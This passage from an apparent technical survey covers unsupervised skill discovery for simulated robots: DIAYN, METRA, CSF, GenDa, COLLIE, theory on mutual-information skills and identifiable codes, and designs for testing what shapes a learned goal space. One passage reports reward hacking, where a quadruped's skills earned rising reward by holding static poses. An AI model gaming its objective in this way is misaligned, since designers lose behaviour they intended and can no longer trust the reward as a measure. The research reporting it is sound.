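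This analysis led to a simpler method called *contrastive successor features*, or CSF. It learns the codes with the contrastive objective and rewards the policy with the first term. CSF also predicts the total future movement of the code in each latent direction (the *successor features*), which lets it calculate the value of an action for any skill. Over six tasks, with ten seeds each, CSF performed about as well as METRA and better than the other methods in most settings. METRA was slightly better at bringing the humanoid to requested goals.

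When Zheng and colleagues put the second term back into CSF's reward, the ant failed to discover useful skills. The paper shows that a Wasserstein distance isn't necessary, but it also confirms that mutual information alone isn't enough. Time steps probably still play the same role in CSF as in METRA, because the code can move only so far in an average step, so a large total movement takes many steps. CSF is also sensitive to how its designers write the score, and three alternatives to the product d · z, including one based on ordinary squared distance, ruined its performance. A later proof about CSF addresses identifiability, which concerns whether training recovers the environment's true variables.

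### How well distance-based skills work in 2026

Covering a lot of ground during training does not guarantee that a skill will work later. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, trained METRA's humanoid from one starting point and then moved it elsewhere. The same skill produced a different path, because the policy had learned to depend on its absolute position. (The first author is Jongchan Park. Seohong Park led the work on LSD and METRA.)

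They also found a problem in how METRA reuses stored episodes. Each episode keeps the skill label under which the agent collected it, but the label's meaning changes as the codes change. If an episode was labelled "north" early in training, the later network may encode it as "east" and so learn from a wrong label.

The GenDa method relabels old episodes with new skills. Each new skill is the direction from the code of an episode's first state to the code of its last, computed with a slowly updated copy of the current network. Without a constraint, every episode might get the same label, so GenDa penalizes labels that point in similar directions. It also trains a separate encoder that leaves out what φ already contains, and gives the policy this encoder's output instead of the full state. Since φ mostly records position, the policy receives information about the robot's body and the requested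 skill but much less about the robot's location.

Park and colleagues tested the skills by freezing them and training a second policy to combine them. The table shows how often the robots reached random goals, averaged over four seeds. All these robots are simulated and observe numbers rather than images.

| Robot and starting point | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
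| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Quadruped, fixed start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Quadruped, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Dog, fixed start | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Fish, fixed start | 0% | 0% | 79% |

On the quadruped, METRA did slightly better than GenDa from the usual starting point, so GenDa's main advantage there is that its skills still work from other places. The dog has a 226-dimensional state and 38-dimensional actions, and neither older method learned useful skills for it.

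GenDa also needed less practice. Its humanoid reached 73% of goals from the fixed start after 2 million steps, compared with 83% after 10 million. Extra practice helped much more in a difficult maze, where success rose from 14% to 41%. The humanoid also still does worse with images, succeeding 48% of the time from a fixed start.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing distance in time encourages large movements and makes it harder to learn the small ones that precise manipulation requires. Distance in time may therefore be the wrong measure for a robot that has to nudge a puck by a centimetre.

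### Choosing what the discriminator sees

Designers can also rule out trivial differences by hiding them from the discriminator. Eysenbach and colleagues got their best result on the ant's waypoint course with a version of DIAYN whose discriminator received only the robot's centre of mass. This discriminator computes q(z | f(s)), where f(s) is the feature that the designers select from the full state s. Two ants in the same place with their legs in different positions now give the discriminator the same input, so the agent no longer earns a reward for posing differently. The agent still has to learn how to walk and which places to visit.

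This specifies which differences matter but not how large they should be. If the feature in the corridor is the cell number, cells 1 and 2 still score as well as cells 1 and 100. Park and colleagues add in their work on LSD that someone has to choose the feature for each robot, and that an agent judged only on its position will neglect behaviours that don't involve travelling.

Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, tested how much the choice of inputs matters for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. They trained 100 skills in simulation and measured what share of the possible velocities, rotation speeds and body tilts the skills covered.

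| What the discriminator sees | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Linear and angular velocity | 42.9% |
| The same, plus body tilt | 49.6% |
| The same, plus joint positions and speeds | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators, each with one group of inputs | 58.7% |

When a single discriminator received all the inputs, reward rose fastest but coverage was worst, because most of the skills consisted of standing still in different poses. The researchers call this *reward hacking*, where the reward increases but the thing it should encourage does not.

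With three discriminators, the reward is the average of their scores. One receives the velocities, another the tilt, and the third the joints. Static poses can score well only on the third, so the robot has to vary its speed and tilt as well. This improved on the best single discriminator by 9.1 percentage points, or 18.3% in relative terms, on a measure that excludes joint positions and so doesn't count variety in poses. Cui and colleagues don't report how much the figures varied between training runs.

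They then ran the learned skills on a real A1 and describe the behaviour as reliable, though they give no success rate. To prepare, they varied friction, masses and motor strength in the simulation. They also penalised collisions, high torque and jerky actions, so even without a task reward, the designers had decided a good deal about how the robot should move.

### Learning from demonstrations and language

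To avoid choosing the feature by hand, Klemsdal and colleagues trained an expert with the normal task reward and recorded ten of its runs, each 1,000 steps long, along with movements from a random policy. They then trained a network to compress each state to three or five numbers and use those numbers to tell the expert's states from the random policy's. They kept only the compressing part of the network and gave DIAYN's discriminator only the compressed state.

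The expert provides examples of interesting states, but the agent doesn't copy them. The half-cheetah expert had learned to run forward, yet the agent also learned to run backward. With five numbers, its furthest backward skill moved 129 units on average over five seeds, compared with 10 for ordinary DIAYN, and its furthest forward skill moved 121 units, compared with 77. Most of the 50 skills still hardly moved.

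The method failed on the ant, whose skills travelled no more than half a unit on average in either direction. The compressed state included the speeds of eight joints as well as the body's forward speed, and twitching a joint is much easier than learning to walk. Examples of walking are not enough for the network to learn which features of walking matter.

According to Luan and colleagues, a more recent method called DoDont uses demonstrations to train a classifier to recognise expert behaviour, then uses the classifier's output as the distance measure. The agent therefore gains most by moving through states that resemble the demonstrations.

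People can also guide skill discovery with language instead of examples. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, mention a 2024 method that does this by prompting a language model. A person describes the context, the model adds what it has learned about such situations, and the agent still has to discover the movements. Hussonnois and colleagues object that people give this guidance before training, when they can't yet know what the agent will do.

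### Asking people during training

One way to guide an agent during training is to show someone two clips and ask which is better. Hussonnois and colleagues used such preferences in earlier work, but in their April 2026 paper they argue that the method works poorly for a varied set of skills. For example, a person who prefers running to falling tells the agent little about jumping. They prove that, under their model of feedback, the chance that a comparison gives information about a relevant type of behaviour shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of types, n, grows.

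They therefore ask for a label, which is either a category such as "running" or "irrelevant". A network learns to predict these labels, and the agent earns an extra reward when its behaviour matches the category assigned to its current skill. Each category is assigned an equal share of the skills, which stops the agent from learning only the easiest category. The agent still earns separate rewards for exploring and for making its skills distinguishable, so it finds different ways to perform the behaviour in each category.

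In the main experiments, a program supplied 1,400 labels based on the benchmark's own task rewards. As expected, since the labels came from the same tasks, the resulting skills usually scored better on them than skills learned without feedback. The advantage over preferences was statistically clear only after the skills were trained further. The effect of clip selection is more informative. Only about 2% of randomly chosen hopper clips showed a relevant behaviour, but selecting clips with the label predictor raised the share to over 50% for every robot.

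Even 40 labels gave better results before further training than a similar method without feedback. People provided the labels in only one test, which used a point moving around a circular room. Researchers from the team gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, and the resulting skills looked similar to those learned from simulated labels. But the human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time, partly because the researchers accepted paths that narrowly missed the target area.

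COLLIE, published in June 2026 by Luan and colleagues, asks for simpler judgements. A labeller marks short clips as good, neutral or bad, and METRA's codes spread those judgements to other states. For any state, COLLIE measures the distance in the latent space to the nearest example of each kind. It converts the three distances into shares p that add up to 1, with closer examples getting larger shares, and calculates a weight

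w = 0 × p(bad) + 1 × p(neutral) + 2 × p(good).

Suppose the nearest bad, neutral and good examples are at distances of 3, 2 and 0.5. The shares are 0.06, 0.17 and 0.77, so w is 1.70. If the good and bad distances are swapped, w is 0.30. COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by this weight, so the same movement earns almost six times as much near the good example as near the bad one. Movement near the bad example still earns some reward, so COLLIE discourages hazards but doesn't forbid them.

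For most tasks it used 40 clips of 20 steps each. The table shows the number of safe squares visited minus the number of unsafe ones, averaged over five seeds. "Ideal weights" means that the designers wrote w themselves with full knowledge of the task.

| Ant task | METRA | COLLIE | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go north | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Stay within a range | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
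| Avoid a hole | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |

METRA did badly on the first two tasks because it covered the forbidden areas as much as the permitted ones. The labels made no clear difference for the hole, probably because it took up little of the floor. COLLIE also beat DoDont on most tasks, but Luan and colleagues had to adapt DoDont to work without its usual expert data. With only ten labelled clips, COLLIE's score for going north fell to 801, with a standard deviation of 654, so results varied widely between runs.

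In a separate test that penalised leaving the permitted range, the average COLLIE skill still scored −913, while the best scored 674, so a user would have to choose carefully from the set. A program that knew the rules supplied the labels in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method would work with labels from ordinary people.

COLLIE assumes that states a few steps apart are usually equally desirable, which lets 40 clips cover a large area. The assumption is least reliable at the edge of a hole, where a single step can turn a good state into a bad one. When Luan and colleagues replaced distance in steps with ordinary distance between raw states, the score for going north fell by half, to 658.

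### Where the missing criterion comes from

People designed all these repairs, but in some of them the environment determines which skills are far apart. If someone built a wall across the corridor with a door at one end, METRA's distances would change without anyone editing the program. Changing the labeller would not affect METRA, but it could give COLLIE a different set of skills in the same environment.

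The environment doesn't contain information about everything people care about. For example, a half-cheetah can flip in a few steps, but a simulator that doesn't model damage can't show whether flipping harms the robot. A person therefore has to decide whether the robot should reach a given state, even though METRA can learn how long it takes to get there.

| Repair | Fault it addresses | Source of the criterion |
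|---|---|---|
| LSD | Tiny differences score as well as large ones | Designers, through the state's numbers and units |
| Controllability-aware discovery | Easy changes count as much as difficult ones | Environment's dynamics, as estimated from the agent's practice |
| METRA and CSF | Skills stay close together, even with images | Environment's dynamics, through time steps |
| GenDa | Old labels become wrong, and skills fail in new places | Environment's dynamics, plus the designers' decision that position should matter less to the policy |
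| Centre of mass as the discriminator's input | Skills differ only in pose | Designers' judgement of what is relevant |
| Three discriminators | Skills vary in only one respect | Designers' grouping of the inputs |
| Expert demonstrations | Most skills are useless | Whoever chose the expert or its task |
| Language guidance | Skills ignore the context | Person who writes the prompt, plus the language model |
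| Category labels | Few skills belong to a wanted type | Human labeller, or a program in most tests |
| COLLIE | Skills enter hazardous or useless areas | Human labeller (a program in the tests), with judgements spread by the environment's dynamics |

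## Working out what the objective and the environment settle in advance

Once the designers have fixed the objective and the environment, a theorist may be able to predict part of a learned goal space before the agent takes its first step. That part does not depend on the agent's own history. Four theoretical results show how much can be predicted this way, although each relies on assumptions that do not hold in real training.

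### Two skills on a grid

The simplest prediction comes from the paper that introduced DIAYN. Eysenbach and colleagues consider an N by N grid where an agent can move up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The agent has two equally likely skills. Each skill visits cells in the proportions it would settle into over an endless episode, so the starting cell doesn't matter.

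Without H[A | S, Z], the bonus for random actions, DIAYN's objective is at its maximum whenever the two skills stay out of each other's cells, as in the corridor of 100 cells. The mutual information is then ln 2 = 0.69 nats. One skill could cover the top half of the grid and the other the bottom half, but two skills that sit in opposite corners would score just as well.

The entropy term separates these cases. A skill that wanders at random over its own half has an action entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 nats in most cells, but less along the border, where one of the four moves would take it into the other skill's half. Eysenbach and colleagues count three-quarters of the full entropy there, so the average is ln 4 × (1 − 1/(2N)). The table applies this to an 8 by 8 grid. The last column uses the weight of 0.1 that DIAYN gives to entropy in practice.

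| Pair of skills | Mutual information | Action entropy | Sum | Sum with entropy weighted 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wander over the whole grid | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| Each sits in its own corner | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.76 |
| Each wanders over its own half | 0.69 | 1.30 | 1.99 | 0.82 |

No pair of skills can have a sum above ln 2 + ln 4 = 2.08. The two halves fall short of this by 0.09, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. The proof therefore shows that an even split is close to optimal. The paper's main text goes further and calls it the unique optimum. (The proof also has the agent stay put at the border, which none of the four moves allows in the middle of a grid. Moving away from the border with probability 1/4 and sideways with probability 3/8 each way covers the half just as evenly and has slightly more entropy, so the conclusion survives.)

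The same count explains why the split should be even. If one skill had a single row and the other had seven, the first would spend all its time at the border, and the average loss of entropy would rise from 0.09 to 0.20. The count also explains where the border should go. On a grid of 4 by 16 cells, the loss is 0.04 nats with a border across the short side and 0.17 with one along the long side. For the same reason, Eysenbach and colleagues expect DIAYN to put borders at bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms.

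On a square grid, however, a left/right split scores exactly as well as a top/bottom one, and swapping the two labels in either split doesn't change the score. The objective and the environment determine the kind of partition, but not which of these four outcomes occurs. That has to depend on the random starting weights or a few early moves. A designer could remove part of the tie by making the room slightly longer in one direction.

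Real DIAYN agents have continuous bodies, limited episodes and neural networks, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that convergence isn't guaranteed under those conditions. Most of Klemsdal and colleagues' half-cheetah skills hardly moved, so the skills clearly hadn't divided the track evenly. The small effect of the random seed in the DIAYN experiments also doesn't show that ties are always broken the same way, because the plots for different seeds show how widely the skills' task rewards vary, which could look the same even if two skills had swapped territories.

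### The behaviours an environment allows

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, extend the question to any environment with a finite number of states. They study mutual information without DIAYN's entropy term and let the method choose how often to use each skill. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less.

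Suppose a puck can rest on the left, in the middle or on the right. The arm has three kinds of push, and each has the same effect wherever the puck was before. The middle spot is slightly raised, so the puck often rolls off it.

| Push | Puck ends left | Puck ends in the middle | Puck ends right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rightward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Towards the middle | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

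If the arm always uses the same push, that row gives the share of time the puck spends in each spot over a long run. The three shares add up to 1, so each policy corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for "always left", "always middle" and "always right". By mixing pushes, the arm can achieve any weighted average of the three rows and nothing else, so the achievable points form a smaller triangle inside the first that doesn't reach its corners.

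With more states and actions, the achievable points form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape with no dents. It has no dents because an agent that can follow either of two policies can also achieve any average of them, for example by choosing one at random at the start of each episode. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is the sum of the shares of time it spends in each state, weighted by each state's reward. This sum always reaches its maximum at a corner, or *vertex*, of the polytope, and each vertex is the best point for some reward.

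### Which behaviours become skills

The mutual information between skills and states equals the average divergence of each skill from the overall mixture,

I(S; Z) = E[D_KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ(s))],

where ρ(s | z) is the share of time skill z spends in state s and ρ(s) is the average over skills. Suppose one skill chooses between leftward and rightward pushes by tossing a coin. Replacing it with two skills, one for each push, leaves the overall average unchanged but makes each skill more distinctive, so the mutual information rises. By this argument, Eysenbach and colleagues show that the learned skills must lie at vertices, and that each is therefore optimal for some reward. The reward need not be one that anybody wants.

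A method that maximizes mutual information will not use every vertex, though. In the puck example, it uses the leftward and rightward pushes half the time each, so the average distribution of outcomes is 0.45 left, 0.10 middle and 0.45 right. Each of these two skills diverges from that average by 0.62 nats, while the push towards the middle diverges by only 0.31. Adding that push as a third, equally frequent skill would lower the mutual information from 0.62 to 0.48 nats. The method therefore leaves it out, and a user who wants the puck in the middle has no skill that puts it there more than 10% of the time, although the arm could do so 40% of the time.

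Adding a third label wouldn't produce the missing behaviour, the push towards the middle. If the designers require three equally frequent skills, as in DIAYN, the mutual information is 0.57 nats when two skills use the same sideways push and 0.48 nats when one of those two pushes towards the middle instead. Training would therefore favour the duplicate.

Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of distinct skills. At the optimum, every skill in use has the same divergence from the average, and no other policy has a larger one. With |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 unknowns, because the shares add up to 1. The common divergence is one more, for a total of |S|. Each skill adds an equation, so |S| skills normally determine all the unknowns, and another skill could have the same divergence only by coincidence.

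The lemma excludes such coincidences by assuming that the vertices are not "concyclic", meaning roughly that no more than |S| of them have the same divergence from a common centre. Under this assumption, the method learns at most |S| distinct skills. The paper's conclusion omits this condition, which matters because symmetry can easily create ties, for example between mirror-image policies in a square room.

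There can be as many as |A|^|S| vertices, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and ten states, that is over a million possible vertices, and the method would keep at most ten of them. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that maximizing mutual information does not, in general, recover every optimal policy. They found examples in which two obvious remedies also fail. One measures information about actions as well as states, and the other trains a separate policy for each combination of state and action.

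For a robot with continuous joint angles, the limit on the number of skills matters little, because DIAYN allows only 50 labels anyway. The missing behaviours matter more in practice. The analysis also assumes that each skill has its own parameters, but real skills share a network that may be unable to represent some achievable behaviours.

DIAYN's entropy term, which designers can include or leave out, also determines whether theory predicts wandering or definite skills. A skill that wanders evenly over half a grid is an average of more definite behaviours, so it is not at a vertex. With mutual information alone and enough labels, the agent would do better to split that skill into its parts.

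Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, describe a method that could in principle find every vertex. It repeatedly chooses a reward, learns the best policy for it and adds that policy to the set, stopping when no new policy would do better than the set on any reward. But the number of rewards to check can grow exponentially with the number of features that describe them, and finding every vertex requires one feature per state. Alegre and colleagues tested the method on tasks with two to four features. A complete set would cover the same vertices for every agent in the environment, so an agent's history would no longer affect which behaviours were available to it.

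### The average as a starting point

Although the skills leave gaps, their average is the best starting point for adapting to a worst-case reward. Suppose an agent with state distribution ρ is given, after training, the reward for which it is least prepared, and adapts by moving to a new distribution, ρ*. Its loss is the reward it still misses plus D_KL(ρ* ‖ ρ), the size of the change. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average over the learned skills is the ρ that minimizes this worst-case loss, and that the minimum equals the maximum mutual information.

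The problem resembles placing a fire station to keep the furthest house as close as possible. A starting policy that keeps the puck on the left 45% of the time, in the middle 10% and on the right 45% is at most 0.62 nats from any achievable policy. Splitting the time evenly among the three spots would put the starting policy 0.77 nats from the leftward policy. The agent can produce the optimal average by picking a skill at random for each episode.

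The theorem treats adaptation as a single exact move from one distribution over states to another. A real agent changes the weights of a network and must find out by trial and error which states the new weights lead to. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". The DIAYN robots started from the single best skill instead of the average, so the theorem also doesn't explain why they learned benchmark tasks faster.

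### Recovering the environment's own variables

The first two results concern which behaviours an agent learns, and the next concerns what its codes represent. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* that, under stated assumptions, CSF (the simplified relative of METRA) learns codes that match the environment's true variables up to a linear transformation.

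If s lists the true variables and o is what the agent observes, the learned code is

φ(o) = As,

where A is a fixed matrix. Suppose the true variables are the puck's coordinates x and y, and the two code numbers are 2x + y and x − y. A puck at (10, 5) has the code (25, 5). Neither number is a coordinate, but a third of their sum is 10, which is x, and subtracting twice the second from the first and dividing by 3 gives 5, which is y. A code containing x² instead of x would not meet this standard.

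A linear code would solve part of the coordinate problem in Skew-Fit. If A is invertible, it scales areas by the same factor everywhere, so goals spread evenly over the codes are also spread evenly over the true variables. But A can still stretch one direction more than another, so distances between codes may not match distances on the table.

The proof rests on six main assumptions.

| Assumption | How practice may differ |
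|---|---|
| The skills are directions of equal length, varied enough to reach every point by weighted combination | The designers may use too few skills |
| Each step changes the true state by the same total amount, in directions clustered around the current skill | Robots stop, hit obstacles and move some joints faster than others |
| Over all the skills, changes in every direction are equally common | Gravity and joint limits make some changes more common |
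| An ideal observer can infer the skill from one change of state | Similar skills can produce the same change |
| The encoder has CSF's product form and training finds the best possible solution | Training usually stops at an approximation |
| Different states never look identical | The robot's hand can hide the puck |

Taken literally, the second and fourth assumptions conflict. The second uses a bell-shaped distribution around each skill's direction, and these distributions overlap, so an observer can't always tell which skill produced a change. At best, the assumptions are approximately compatible.

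Reizinger and colleagues cite plots by Zheng and colleagues as support for the second and third assumptions. But those plots show how the learned codes change, and the assumptions are about the true state. The plots would support the assumptions directly only if the codes already matched the true variables closely, which the theorem is meant to establish.

It is also unclear what makes a variable "true". One simulator could record the puck's position as x and another as x². Steps of equal size in x are unequal in x², so the assumptions can't hold exactly for both. The theorem recovers the description in which steps are equal, if there is one. In the experiments, the true variables were the ones the simulators' programmers had chosen.

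### Tests with simulated robots

Reizinger and colleagues trained CSF on a half-cheetah, an ant and a quadruped using numerical states as observations, and on a quadruped using images. They fitted a linear map between the learned codes and the true variables and measured how much of the variation it explained. With numerical states, the fit was strong both for the codes and for their changes from one step to the next. With images, it was still strong for the codes but only moderate for the changes, which the main theorem is about.

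The tests with numerical states are easier than they look, because the encoder could succeed by copying its input. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the encoder doesn't have to keep all the information. But to help it recover the true variables, they gave it skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged and so make copying easier. They also set the number of latent dimensions to the number of true variables, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment wouldn't know. The image test is therefore more convincing.

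Two more experiments with the ant varied what the designers control. In the first, the ant practised with a fixed set of skills instead of drawing new ones throughout training. With too few skills, the ant visited fewer states and its codes matched the true variables less well. A larger fixed set gave a good match. This agrees with the theorem, which requires at least one more skill than there are true variables, or 30 for the ant's 29 dimensions.

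The second experiment varied the number of latent dimensions. With fewer than 29, the codes could no longer represent all the true variables linearly, and the fit got worse. The ant still did well on benchmark tasks when the researchers picked its best skill for each. Performance had a local peak at 29 dimensions but didn't rise steadily towards it. An agent can therefore have useful skills without recovering the full state. Reizinger and colleagues note that CSF is designed for small latent spaces, so the theorem doesn't cover much of its normal use.

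The theorem also bears on DIAYN's entropy bonus. Reizinger and colleagues show that if the agent chooses every action with equal probability, its movements don't depend on the skill, and it has nothing to learn its codes from. They see this as a reason to avoid strong entropy bonuses. The proof covers only this extreme case, so it doesn't show that DIAYN's weight of 0.1 does any harm.

To the extent that the assumptions hold, CSF's latent space is closer to something the agent discovers than something it invents. Two agents could explore in a different order and still learn codes that are related by a linear map. The same skill label would do different things for each agent, though, because A can differ between runs. Skill (1, 0) might move one robot north and the other north-west.

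### Why pictures alone are not enough

The corresponding result for variational autoencoders is negative. A code is *disentangled* if changing one true factor, such as the puck's x position, changes only one number in the code. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a disentangled code from pictures alone without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

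The theorem starts with two or more independent latent variables. It shows that there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that each new variable depends on all the old ones, while their overall distribution stays the same. Suppose a VAE's two latent numbers, x and y, record the puck's position and are independent, each with a bell-shaped distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

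a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (x − y)/√2.

The rotated coordinates (a, b) are also independent, with the same bell-shaped distributions as (x, y). A decoder that reverses the rotation before drawing the picture produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no collection of pictures, however large, can show whether (x, y) or (a, b) is the true pair.

A rotation would not affect RIG's reward, because it leaves straight-line distances unchanged. Other scramblings would, such as rotating each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The points (1, 0) and (2, 0) are 1 unit apart. If the first stays put and the second makes a quarter turn to (0, 2), they are 2.24 units apart, but the distribution of pictures is the same. The pictures therefore don't determine which goals count as close together. The network and its training probably discourage extreme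 twists, but that is a result of the designers' choices.

The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the proof covers only priors with independent variables, although a similar result probably holds for other priors.

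Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models to find out what determines how well the factors separate. They used six variants of the VAE on seven sets of images, with six strengths for each variant's extra penalty and 50 random seeds for each combination. The choice of variant explained an average of 37% of the variation in the scores, and variant and penalty strength together explained 59%. They attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed.

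These percentages describe disentanglement scores, not how much of a goal space comes from chance. Every model had the same network architecture and ten latent numbers, so the experiment couldn't show how much architecture matters. The images came from fixed data sets, so an agent's actions couldn't influence the results. Still, the experiment shows that the seed can matter a great deal even when the designers have fixed everything else.

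Designers would also struggle to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors. Locatello and colleagues chose the best variant and penalty strength using one seed, then compared a model trained with those settings and another seed against a randomly chosen model. On the same images and the same measure of disentanglement, the selected settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time. On different images, the figure fell to 59.3%. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately the model rebuilds an image, did not reliably identify the good runs either.

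It's not clear how much this matters for a robot's performance. Locatello and colleagues list RIG among several systems that successfully used a VAE of this kind, but they doubt that disentanglement explains the success. RIG's reward depends on distances in the whole latent space, and its policy can learn to use mixed axes.

### Why the two results are compatible

Reizinger and colleagues' result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the two concern different methods and set different standards. Locatello and colleagues count a 45-degree rotation as a failure, while Reizinger and colleagues count it as a success because it is a linear map. CSF also receives more information than a VAE, including pairs of consecutive observations and which skill was running, and the proof makes strong assumptions about how each skill changes the state. Together, the information and assumptions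 rule out the nonlinear distortions that a set of separate images allows.

Locatello and colleagues suggested interaction and the order of events as promising sources of this missing information. The impossibility theorem applies to a robot like the one in RIG, because its encoder learns from separate pictures, even though the robot's own movements may have produced them. With CSF, the agent has to act in varied ways to recover the true variables, but any sufficiently varied practice should lead to the same ones, so its particular history should not determine what they are.

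### What remains for the agent's history

As in the proof that Skew-Fit converges, these results mostly describe where training ends under ideal conditions and ignore the route. They leave four openings for the agent's own history:

- *Ties.* Early moves may decide whether two skills divide a square room top/bottom or left/right, and which label goes with which half.
- *Unfinished training.* An agent that happens to practise some behaviours first may stop before it reaches the predicted optimum, with those behaviours better developed than the rest.
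- *Missing experience.* The theorems about behaviour take every achievable policy into account, but a real agent may never try some of them, and an encoder that learns from practice sees only the states the agent has visited.
- *The arrangement of the codes.* Different practice could lead CSF to a different matrix A, or lead a VAE that retrains on the robot's own pictures to a different set of axes and distances.

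Random starting weights could produce the same differences in the first, second and fourth cases, even if behaviour contributed nothing. Chance can also determine which states the agent visits. If one robot divides a room into top and bottom and another divides it into left and right, the theory shows that both outcomes are possible, but not whether the robots' early movements caused the difference.

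## Testing what shaped a learned goal space

Suppose two puck robots built to the same plan end up with different goal spaces, one with a gap at the left edge and the other with a gap at the right. To find out whether chance or the robots' own pushes caused the difference, an experimenter has to vary one factor, hold the other fixed and compare the resulting spaces. The same procedure can test the effects of the architecture, the objective and the environment.

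### Changing one source at a time

The experimenter trains a baseline system several times. She then changes one source, trains the new version the same number of times, and measures how much its goal spaces differ from the baseline's. She needs the repeats because two runs of the same design rarely produce exactly the same space. If the baseline runs differ from each other as much as they differ from the changed runs, the change had no detectable effect.

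| Source | A change that would test it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Give the encoder ten latent numbers instead of four |
| Objective | Raise the VAE's penalty weight β from 5 to 20 |
| Environment | Tilt the table so that the puck drifts to the left |
| Random seed | Start the networks from different random weights |
| History of action | Train the encoder on pictures from another robot's practice |

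It is hard to change β while holding everything else fixed. With a higher β, the encoder may stop representing the puck. The robot then sets goals that concern only its arm, pushes the puck less and collects fewer pictures of it moving, so its history changes along with its objective. If the experimenter lets this happen, she measures the *total* effect of β, including its effect on the robot's behaviour. To measure the *direct* effect, she can train both encoders on the same pictures, recorded from one run.

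Seeds cause the same difficulty, because different starting weights lead to different early goals and so to different pictures. The experimenter can separate the effect of the history from that of the starting weights by recording two practice runs, choosing two sets of starting weights, and training an encoder on each of the four combinations. The gap is due to the history if it depends on which recording the encoder was trained on, and to chance if it depends on the starting weights.

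Chance events, such as a lucky first push, can also affect what a recording contains. To test whether early behaviour has lasting effects, the experimenter could steer the arm to the left for the first thousand steps in some runs and to the right in others, then let the robots practise freely. If the gaps still differ systematically between the two groups at the end of training, the early movements had a lasting effect, regardless of what would normally have caused them.

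### A learner that never chooses

A *yoked control* trains one learner on another's experience. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapts the experiment to agents that play video games.

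In the "tandem" setup, an active agent plays a game and learns from a record of its own play. A passive agent has the same architecture and learning rule but different starting weights. It trains on the same batches of data in the same order, and it plays only when the researchers test it. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agents generally played much worse than the active ones. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

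Passive agents seem to do worse mainly because they can't test their own mistakes. If an active agent overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. If a passive agent overrates an action that the active one almost never takes, it has little data to correct the estimate. Extra training on the same data made the passive agents worse. Letting them collect 10–20% of their own data reduced the gap substantially, and letting them collect half closed it.

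Ostrovski and colleagues also ruled out different starting weights as the cause. They copied a partly trained agent, stopped training the original, and trained the copy on the original's continuing play. Although the copy started with the same weights as the original, its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

This result carries over to goal spaces only in part. A VAE takes no actions, so it cannot overrate them. A passive encoder trained on the same pictures in the same order, with the same starting weights and random noise, will match the active one apart from rounding errors. The robot's choices can therefore affect the encoder only by changing the pictures.

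A passive robot could have the same latent space as an active one but a different policy, and so fail to push the puck to most of the goals in that space. An experimenter who compared only which goals the two robots could reach might mistake this failure of control for a difference in how they represent goals.

In agents whose features are trained to predict reward, passive learning may damage the features too. A passive game-player played about as well as the active agent when it used the active agent's network and trained only its own last layer.

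Ostrovski and colleagues suggest using the tandem setup to study how changing the learning algorithm affects an agent's representation without also changing its behaviour. This would test the direct effect. In their one trial of the idea, they compared game scores, and the alternative algorithm did better in some games and worse in others.

### Comparing two spaces

Two encoders can encode the same table as different numbers, so comparing their codes directly would show little. The experimenter can instead run both encoders on the same set of pictures and look for relationships between the codes.

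One option is a linear fit, which Reizinger and colleagues used to compare CSF's codes with the true variables. Here, the experimenter would find the linear map that best predicts one encoder's codes from the other's, then test it on new pictures. She should do this in both directions. If encoder A records the arm and the puck while encoder B records only the arm, A's codes predict B's perfectly, but B's codes can't predict the part of A's codes that records the puck.

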